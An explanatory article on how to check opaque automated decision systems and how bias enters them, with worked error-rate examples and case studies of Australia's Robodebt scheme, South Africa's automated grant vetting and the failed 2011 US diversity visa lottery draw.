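# Checking what opaque automated decision systems do, and how bias enters them

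## What an automated decision system is and what can be checked about it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces a score or ranking on which the decision largely rests. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a guide from the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police among the users of these systems. Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, in *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, define automated decisions broadly, as those that rely on a system that limits human judgment. They add that the practice is older than the digital computer, since companies and governments have long decided cases by complex and opaque rules.

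The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three ways of producing the rule inside the software. People may write the rule by hand, as they do for most welfare benefits, and programmers then translate it into code. The other two ways use machine learning, meaning software that derives its rule from examples. The software may imitate earlier human judgments, such as the marks that teachers gave to essays. Or it may search past records for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, and a bank or agency then acts on the prediction.

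### One application, step by step

An invented city that pays a housing allowance buys a risk score from a software company to catch incorrect claims before it pays them. The company that builds the system is its designer, and the city, which uses it and sets its thresholds and consequences, is its operator. With two parties involved, it becomes unclear which of them is responsible for what. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, observes that an organisation rarely makes all the relevant choices about the system it deploys, and that the effects of some early choices appear only once the system is running.

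A woman applying for the allowance enters her rent, her household and her income, which varies from month to month. The city adds from its own files that she moved house in the past year. These are the inputs, and they already leave out much of her situation. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) gives a real example from Germany, where assessors decide on care allowances using a form that rates independence in everyday activities on a four-point scale. The form is poorly suited to recording conditions that come and go, so the rating of someone whose needs fluctuate may be unjustified even if the assessor fills in every box correctly.

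The company built its model from the city's old applications, each labeled "correct" or "incorrect". A label is the recorded answer that a model is trained to predict. A learning program searched for the input weights that best reproduced these labels. Suppose the result is a short table of points. Every applicant starts with 20. Irregular income adds 25, a move in the past year adds 15, and a missing document adds 10. The woman has irregular income, moved in the past year, and has complete papers, so her score is 20 + 25 + 15 = 60.

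A score has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. The city has set a threshold of 55. It flags and investigates every applicant who scores at least that, and holds back the money during the investigation. The threshold affects whom the city can investigate, as well as how many people. An applicant with a steady income can score at most 45, so the city will never investigate such an applicant, whatever else is in the file. Nobody at the company or the city wrote that policy down, but it follows from the designer's points and the operator's threshold together.

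The target is the quantity the designer chose to have the model predict, and it may differ from what the operator cares about. The city cares about fraud, but the label its model predicts is whether a caseworker once marked a claim as incorrect. That label includes honest mistakes and the office's own errors, and it leaves out any fraud that nobody investigated. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the same point about hiring. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first decide whether good means selling the most or never being late. If poorer staff live further from work, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage, however well they perform otherwise.

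Another gap between the recorded outcome and the one a system should predict arises when the operator's own action changes the outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes child welfare hotlines, where workers decide which reports about a child to investigate. They need to know how likely a new report is if they do nothing. This target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome Y for a child with recorded features X if the agency does not step in. For families the agency did investigate, the records contain only what happened after the investigation, which may have lowered the risk. A model that predicts recorded outcomes could therefore rate children as safe when it was the agency's help that had made them safe. The same problem arises in job training, where the target is what someone would earn without the course, and nobody observed that for people who took it.

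Irregular income in the city's table is a proxy, which is an input or target that stands in for something else. The designer may have meant it to stand in for the chance of a reporting mistake, but it also stands in for hourly paid work, and so for whichever groups hold most of those jobs.

A caseworker at the end of the chain sees the number 60 and must decide what to do. Officials may approve what the computer recommends because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise, or because following it shifts the blame. Researchers call this tendency to defer to the computer automation bias. But Rieke and colleagues also report that people sometimes override a score out of self-interest, or prefer a human prediction to a measurably better computed one. Checking whether the caseworker is a real safeguard therefore requires observation.

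### Why people cannot see in

The applicant knows none of this. The Berkeley researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), and they call for different remedies.

One reason a system can be opaque is deliberate secrecy. The company may refuse to publish its points table, even though the table is simple, because a competitor could copy it or applicants could game it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that even easily understood models, such as decision trees, can be kept hidden as trade secrets, and that an exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act lets the federal government refuse requests about outside software built into its systems. Rieke and colleagues report that media law students at the University of Maryland asked all 50 US states for documents, data and source code on algorithms in criminal justice. Most states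 refused, but one handed over the source code of a model that predicts reoffending. Even the existence of a system can be secret. The United States kept certain people off commercial flights long before the public learned that there was a no-fly list.

Another source of opacity is lack of technical knowledge. If the city published its code, most applicants, caseworkers and judges could not read it. Even experts can struggle, because programs often have many thousands of lines by many authors and depend on other people's software. Disclosure therefore does little for an applicant unless someone qualified reads the code on her behalf.

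Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the complexity of learned models. A person can follow a model that adds up three inputs. When thousands of inputs interact, the engineers who built the model may be able to print out every weight and still be unable to explain in human terms why one applicant scored higher than another. How much of the opacity this explains is disputed. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) argued that commentators may overestimate it, since many decision systems used fairly simple models. That argument is weaker now. By 2026, EFF was warning that many of the most popular AI designs are not interpretable, explainable and auditable, as it demands of any system behind a consequential government decision.

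The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose to build it for a purpose and decided that it was fit for that purpose. Those people had reasons, and others can demand to know who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, since aviation systems are also complex and their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. In his view, opacity reflects who holds power over the system, because the people who control it know how it works, or could find out, and the people it affects cannot make them tell.

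Kroll's argument is partly a description and partly a demand. Kroll concedes that some organisations apply learning software to data without considering what the result should capture. These organisations may have no good reasons on file to disclose. Kroll calls this malpractice, which rightly blames the organisation but does not give the applicant her reasons. Still, the argument changes what a checker should ask for. Even if the model is unreadable, people can read the contract, the test results and the minutes of the meeting at which the city chose 55.

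Kroll separates two ways to understand a system, by its design and by its inputs, outputs and effects. What a checker can do depends on access. Outside testing means checking a system only by its inputs and outputs. For example, a tester can submit invented applications that are identical except for one field and see whether the result changes. Inside access means having the model file, the code, the training data or internal records. According to *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four British regulators, tests of outputs can establish that there is a problem but generally do not reveal its cause or its cure. To find those, an auditor has to look at the data, code and methods. A third type of audit examines whether the organisation has proper policies and followed them, and may not involve looking at any software.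 The findings of any of these checks may no longer hold after the model is retrained, which can happen weekly or even daily.

### Five questions for a checker

A checker's access to a system determines what evidence they can collect. That evidence may help answer one question about the system but not another, and there are at least five questions that each need a separate answer.

The city's decisions have procedural regularity if it decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. Software should make this easy, since a program applies its instructions the same way each time. But programmers make mistakes, and where a policy is vague they may decide what it means themselves, and so make policy without authority. The textbook chapter recalls that British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of flawed software. To check whether the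 city followed its stated rule, an auditor needs the published rule, the points table and a log of past cases, and can then recompute the scores. Kroll points out that designers can make any system reproducible in this way, even one that uses random numbers.

To check whether the outcomes are accurate, an auditor compares the flags with the truth about each claim. The rule that produced the flags hardly matters for this check, but the evidence of the truth must be independent of the score. If caseworkers mark a claim as incorrect partly because the computer flagged it, the system will seem accurate because its flags influenced the findings it is checked against.

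To check whether outcomes are even across groups, the auditor makes the same comparison separately for, say, women and men, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. The results are limited as evidence of harm. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. In the city, a false flag that delays the rent by two days and one that leads to an eviction count the same in any error rate.

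The woman with 60 points cares more about what caused the decision in her case than about any average. With a steady income she would have scored 35, and without the recent move 45, so each of the two facts was necessary for the flag. A letter that gives her those two facts is a faithful explanation, meaning that it names what actually caused the output. A letter that cites "incomplete documents" might sound just as plausible, but it would be false. Kroll warns that software can attach an explanation to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one, and that people inclined to trust computers may then trust the error more. When the points are secret, an outsider can approximate a faithful explanation by changing one input at a time and holding the rest constant, provided the operator lets anyone submit that many applications.

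It may be illegitimate for the city to score applicants for suspicion at all, or to use this kind of data to do it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that this question comes first, because legitimacy determines whether a system should have power over people, while fairness concerns how to exercise that power. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan agree, and warn that firms can equalise results between groups relatively easily without answering objections to using the system at all. But the order is not strict. They also hold that a decision rule has no justification if it does nothing for the decision maker's goals, and someone has to measure the outcomes to learn whether the city's rule serves its goals.

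### Working and being inspectable

An automated decision system works if its outputs serve the operator's purpose reliably enough for the stakes, on the people the operator actually scores. It is inspectable if a person can follow how the inputs produced the output. People arguing about these systems often treat the two properties as the same.

A system needs more than a good test score to count as one that "works". Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model relies on a correlation between dressing well and repaying loans. The correlation may be strong in the training data, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy,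 and the correlation would weaken once borrowers learned to dress up for the bank.

Whether people can follow how a system decides and whether the system works are separate properties. In the textbook chapter's example, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Anyone can understand that rule and verify that the coach applied it to every runner, but it will not produce a winning team. A second coach might use a large neural network, trained on video of thousands of runners, whose picks win season after season. Judging by those results, the system works, although no one can trace how the video led to its choices. People disagree on the separate question of whether such reliability is enough when someone loses a benefit and is given no reasons.

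### Counting the errors

An auditor needs measures of error to judge whether a system works, and for whom. Suppose the city scores 1,000 applicants, 500 each in groups A and B, and investigators later establish the truth about every claim. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the property in question, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
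| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Correct claims | 450 | 400 | 850 |
| Flagged, claim incorrect | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Flagged, claim correct | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 80 / 500 = 16% | 160 / 500 = 32% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |
| False positive rate | 40 / 450 = 8.9% | 80 / 400 = 20% | 120 / 850 = 14.1% |
| False discovery rate | 40 / 80 = 50% | 80 / 160 = 50% | 120 / 240 = 50% |

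The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims who are flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose claims were correct. The last two have the same numerator, the 40 or 80 people whom the city investigated although their claims were correct, but their different denominators can lead to opposite verdicts. Half the flags are wrong in each group, so a flag is equally reliable in both. Yet an honest applicant from group B was more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant from group A. Both findings are correct, and when base rates differ, an imperfect system generally cannot equalize all such measures at once.

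The measures also differ in how hard they are to obtain. An auditor can calculate the selection rate from just the list of decisions and each applicant's group. The false discovery rate also requires the results of the investigations, which the city will normally have. To calculate the false positive rate, someone must also investigate people the system never flagged, and an operator has little reason to do so unless an auditor insists on a random sample.

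Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is the easiest figure for sellers to quote, but it would be misleading here. The system wrongly flags 120 people and misses 30 incorrect claims, so it is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. A system that flagged nobody would miss all 150 incorrect claims and also be right 85% of the time.

### Where bias comes from

The table doesn't show why group B fares worse. Group B's claims may contain more errors, perhaps because irregular incomes are harder to report. Or the points table may give heavy weight to something that is common in group B but has little to do with errors. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word bias only for systematic and unfair discrimination against certain people or groups, and sorted it by origin into pre-existing, technical and emergent.

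Pre-existing bias is present in society or an institution before anyone writes the software. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and developed a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier selections had apparently done so. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warn that models in general can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers through training data. A designer can pass on this bias without sharing it or even knowing about it.

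Technical bias arises in the design itself, often when designers force a human matter into a form that a computer can process. The textbook chapter gives the example of a system that determined who could have a state-provided caregiver. Its form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee because the applicant's foot was missing. A caseworker free to use judgment would have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no field for a missing foot.

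Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when the population, the surrounding values or the system's purpose has changed from what the designers had in mind. Rieke and colleagues give the example of American credit scores. Designers built most of them to predict events such as loan defaults, but employers later began using them to judge job applicants, as if they measured responsibility or character. A person who spent their savings on a hospital bill could then lose a job offer because of a score that was not designed for hiring. Even a thorough audit at launch would have missed this problem, because it would have tested the score on borrowers.

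## Robodebt: a simple rule that the people affected could not check

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to bill people for welfare payments it believed they should not have received, a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn in each fortnight, so a debt calculated only from this average was unlawful. In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of that amount.

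Much of what is known about the scheme's inner workings comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. Catherine Holmes led it, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

### How the software produced a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, operated Robodebt. It obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each recipient, and software compared this total with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient, asking them to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, sent details that did not settle the difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given,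 often the whole financial year. It recorded an overpayment wherever the averaged income was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit.

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other 13 with no income. She correctly reports zero each time she claims. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26, assigning her A$1,000 in every fortnight.

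The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. If she earned A$1,000 in a fortnight, she would be due 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
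| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the department alleges a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, and the 10% penalty it could add would bring that to A$6,435.

If her employer had entered the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the first 13 fortnights only, and the debt would have disappeared. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year, so whether she received a bill could depend on how carefully a former employer had filled in a tax form. Even exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose hours varied during the job.

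### Who the rule hit, and why the department chose it

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year, but inaccurate for people with casual, seasonal or part-year work. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it also fails for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Applying the same division by 26 to everyone disadvantaged these groups, even though the code did not single them out and the system had no training data that could have introduced bias.

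The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt began. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts that officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A difference may be small and may go in either direction, so 95% is not the share of debts that were false. Still, it is a very bad result for a method meant to prove that someone owed a particular sum.

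Before Robodebt, the department had occasionally used averaging, often with the recipient's agreement, when other evidence suggested that the income had been regular. For years, officers had also compared tax records with declared income, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to look into a case. Each year they reviewed the 20,000 or so files most likely to contain large overpayments, and asked employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, the department could turn the mismatch itself into a debt. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, more than 14 times what officers would have reviewed in three years at the old rate.

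The bias in the outcomes therefore came mainly from the operator's policy. The government wanted savings, and it promised A$1.7 billion over five years from the 2015 budget package that contained the scheme, most of it from matching income records. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The commission heard that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. It found that the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, although staff might have noticed that a job had ended in December.

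### Proving that a debt did not exist

Under Robodebt, recipients had to gather evidence against a debt, whereas previously the department had to gather evidence for it. Recipients could need records from as far back as five years, though the department's own website told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare. The department could legally demand the records from employers, and its officers had done so under the old procedure.

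The letters made checking harder. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number to force people online. The letters asked recipients to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned. Many did, since the amount was right for the year as a whole. Nobody warned them that the department would average the figure and bill them based on the result. The debt notices that followed did not explain how the software had calculated the sum.

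Some people never saw a letter, because they had left the welfare system years before and the department used their old addresses. About 60% of recipients in the 2015 pilots did not respond. The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts.

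Counting silence as confirmation also made the accuracy statistics unreliable. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. Neither figure could measure error, because if people who don't answer automatically get a debt, most letters will end in debts whether or not anyone owes anything.

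In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had staff carry out a manual step before the system applied averaging. This changed little, because their job was to apply the same unlawful method.

### The legal advice and what became of it

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. Its lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services then sent Social Services a draft brief for ministers. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the draft, along with the reference to the need for new law. The final brief, which Morrison signed in February 2015, did mention that the law would have to change.

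The proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out the warning and did not mention averaging. It falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found that Morrison knew averaging was still part of the plan and allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was established practice. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, which she called an oversight.

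When public criticism grew in early 2017, Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers. The opinion approved averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. The commission concluded that it was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure. Officials gave it to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and was examining the scheme. They at first withheld the 2014 opinion. After further questions they handed that over too, but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited that report against their critics for the next two years.

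Some recipients reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but neither appealed nor changed its practice. It could continue more easily because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never had the draft finalised.

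The scheme ended only after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. While those cases were pending, the government consulted the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaged tax data alone.

### Compensation and accountability

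In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected through averaging and to cancel the outstanding debts. It settled a class action for a further A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. The royal commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

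Beach approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, with A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People whose money the government took for an averaged debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. People who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths the scheme contributed to can also claim if they suffered psychiatric illness as a result. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices had testified to the commission.

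The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts were based on income details they gave in reply to the first letter, because that calculation was lawful. They also had to search for years-old payslips at short notice.

*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people have registered. The lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. The government expects payments to start before the end of 2026 and has exempted them from debt recovery and the income test for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The court heard that individual assessments may take until July 2028.

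Consequences for individuals have been limited. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct as the law defines it, which is a narrower question than whether they had done their jobs properly. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

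### South Africa's automated grant checks

A disputed system in South Africa refuses payments in advance instead of reclaiming them later. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the vetting in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). People have had to apply online since 2022, and appeals are also online. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and looks for them in government databases, and in many cases the regulations treat its result as final.

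One test was whether any money had arrived in the applicant's account. A deposit is a poor proxy for income because it may be a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. Robodebt assigned real income to the wrong fortnight, while this test counted money that wasn't income. In both countries, the errors affected poor people with irregular finances and saved the operator money.

Gaffley reports that the number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, out of an estimated 18.3 million people in the target group. The fall doesn't by itself prove that the software was wrong, because the regulations also set who qualified. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) gives more direct evidence from the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which reported a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99%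 rejection rate on appeal. Both organisations were suing the government, so these figures come from one side of the case. But if roughly a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeal process should have reversed far more than 1% of those appealed, unless people with good cases rarely appealed.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with living costs, and increase the grant over time. Judge Leonard Twala also found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*). If that finding stands, the software was carrying out the operator's policy when it excluded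 people.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved its judgment and had not delivered it by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

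### Would publishing the rule have been enough?

There is a good case for publishing the rule, since anyone who can divide by 26 can see that averaging spreads the pay from a half-year job across the whole year. A notice that set out the formula and its inputs would have given the woman in the example a faithful explanation of her debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

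By January 2017 the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced them. The essential rule was public, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's remark that the coded rules would stay in place until people changed them, and the people who could change them did not want to.

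Recipients who knew the formula still needed their payslips to show that a debt was wrong, and some had lost them. An individual right to an explanation, the subject of the Austrian Dun & Bradstreet case, would have helped those who received the letter and still had their records. Most of the others needed the department to have to prove the debt, as it had before.

The Ombudsman's office, which knew more than the public did, examined the rules behind the software and was satisfied with them. The code could show that the department averaged income, but not that the law allowed it, and officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. A proof that the department had followed a fixed rule in every case, like that proposed for the US visa lottery, would have counted in Robodebt's favour.

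Disclosure might have worked in March 2015 if Cabinet had seen the word "averaging" next to the lawyers' warning. The commission thought that a law to permit the scheme would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public. It therefore also recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing the tribunal's first-level decisions on significant points of welfare law, and considering a body with power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government has accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. Terry Carney, a law professor who had criticised the scheme in a ruling as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

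The South African deposit test is as easy to state as averaging. An applicant who knew of it could work out that she was refused the grant because of a loan from her sister, but she would still need an official with the authority to accept her explanation.

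## The US visa lottery: proving that a fixed rule was followed

The US diversity visa lottery offers permanent residence to people from countries that have sent few immigrants to the United States. The State Department runs the lottery under a simple, public rule. By law, it must distribute the visas "strictly in a random order". The software that produced the results published in May 2011 did not apply this lawful rule, whereas Robodebt's software applied an unlawful rule as its operator intended.

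### A draw without chance

The department's regulations prescribe three steps, according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on the failed draw. As applications arrive online over thirty days, software numbers them within each region of the world. A computer puts each region's numbers in random order. The department then takes people from the top of each list until it has 100,000 winners, who may apply for one of 50,000 visas. Almost 15 million applications came in for the 2012 lottery, so the average chance of winning was about 1 in 150.

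The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Four days later it took the website down, because people had complained that nearly all the winners had applied on 5 or 6 October 2010, the first two days of the application period. By then 22,316 people believed they had won, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After 'painful' blunder, green card lottery results released today*. The department declared the draw void and held a second one in July. Most of the people who had sued over the first draw did not win the second. The court refused to restore the first result. The first draw had broken the rule of random order, and reinstating its winners would have been at least as unfair to the winners of the second.

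The new program was supposed to shuffle the applications, but it took them in the order in which the database had stored them. As a result, 98% of the winners came from the first two days. The other 2% had applied later in the month. When applications arrived very quickly, the database left gaps on the hard drives, which it then filled with these later applications.

For years the department had used a commercial statistics package for the shuffle. In November 2010, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), its managers asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor wrote, tested and installed the program without involving the department's own verification team. The tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A program that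 simply took the first people in line would pass both tests. Comparing the winners' application dates with everyone else's would have exposed the error. If applications had arrived evenly, a random draw would have taken about 7% of the winners from the first two days.

Outsiders caught this error from the results alone because it was so large. If an official had added ten friends to the 100,000 winners, the dates would have looked normal. Some would-be immigrants suspect that the United States favours certain people, and winners may face reprisals at home from those who take a visa as a sign that the winner secretly worked for American agencies. The department therefore needs evidence that can convince people who never entered the lottery and do not trust it.

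### What procedural regularity requires

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, chose the lottery to show how an agency could produce such evidence. They wanted it to prove procedural regularity, which they trace to the constitutional principle that rules must be general and not made for one person's case. They break it down into four conditions:

- The operator used the same rule for every decision.
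- It fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The first draw of 2011 applied one rule to everyone: first come, first served. It failed because the department had announced a different rule and promised equal chances whatever the day of application. Requiring the rule to be fixed early guards against a subtler abuse. A tax office that already has particular people in mind could give extra weight to one postcode, one gender and one month of birth, which may single out one taxpayer without naming them.

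### Why publishing the source code would not settle it

A programmer reading the department's code might well have noticed that the shuffle was missing, but making code public does not guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for two years even though anyone could read the code.

Even a perfect reading of the published code can't show whether the department ran it. Logs of what a program did don't prove this either, because they are ordinary files that an operator can rewrite. Kroll and colleagues give an example from American elections, where officials had to use certified voting software but in many cases installed newer, uncertified versions to get bug fixes or new functions.

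Random selection makes the problem worse. The lottery software appears to have taken its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get different winners and could neither confirm nor refute the published result. An official could exploit this by running the unmodified program a few hundred times and publishing a draw in which a chosen person won, since someone with an average chance wins about once in 150 draws. Insiders have rigged lotteries before. An employee of the association behind several American state lotteries received a ten-year sentence after installing software on the machine that drew the numbers and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

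There is also a mathematical limit on checking programs. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do (one that some programs have and others lack). Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given lottery program takes people in order of arrival. A programmer could then write a lottery program that runs the checker on its own code, shuffles the applications if the result is yes, and takes them in order of arrival if the result is no. Either result would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

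The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still check a particular program, especially one designed to be checked. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an agency should build the evidence into the system from the start, since nobody can reliably add it afterwards.

Full disclosure would also have to include the list of applicants, many of whom do not want anyone to know they applied. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but it could then assign the winning numbers to its favourites after the draw.

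### Sealing the rule and the list

The proposed remedy starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a woman wants to prove after a football match that she predicted the score, without revealing her prediction beforehand. She writes "2–1" followed by a long random string, and runs the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. She publishes the code before the match. Afterwards she reveals the text, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same code.

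A commitment is binding, meaning that she cannot later claim to have written "3–0". To do so, she would need a different text that produces the same code, and no practical amount of computing would find one. It is also hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about her prediction. This requires the random string, because without it a rival could calculate the codes of all the likely scores and see which one matched.

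The State Department would publish one commitment to its program long before the draw, and another to the complete list of applications in a fixed order. If the department later had to show either the program or the list to a court, the court could check that nobody had changed it. The department could still refuse to reveal what it had committed to, or what it had committed to may be nonsense. In either case, everyone would know that something was wrong, but not what it was.

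### A seed that nobody controls

The program takes all its random choices from one number, the seed, so that the draw can be repeated. For example, in a lottery with five applicants, numbered 1 to 5, and two visas, the program could multiply each applicant's number by the seed, divide the result by 11 and keep the remainder. The applicants with the two smallest remainders would win the visas.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Winners |
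|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder with seed 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 and 5 |
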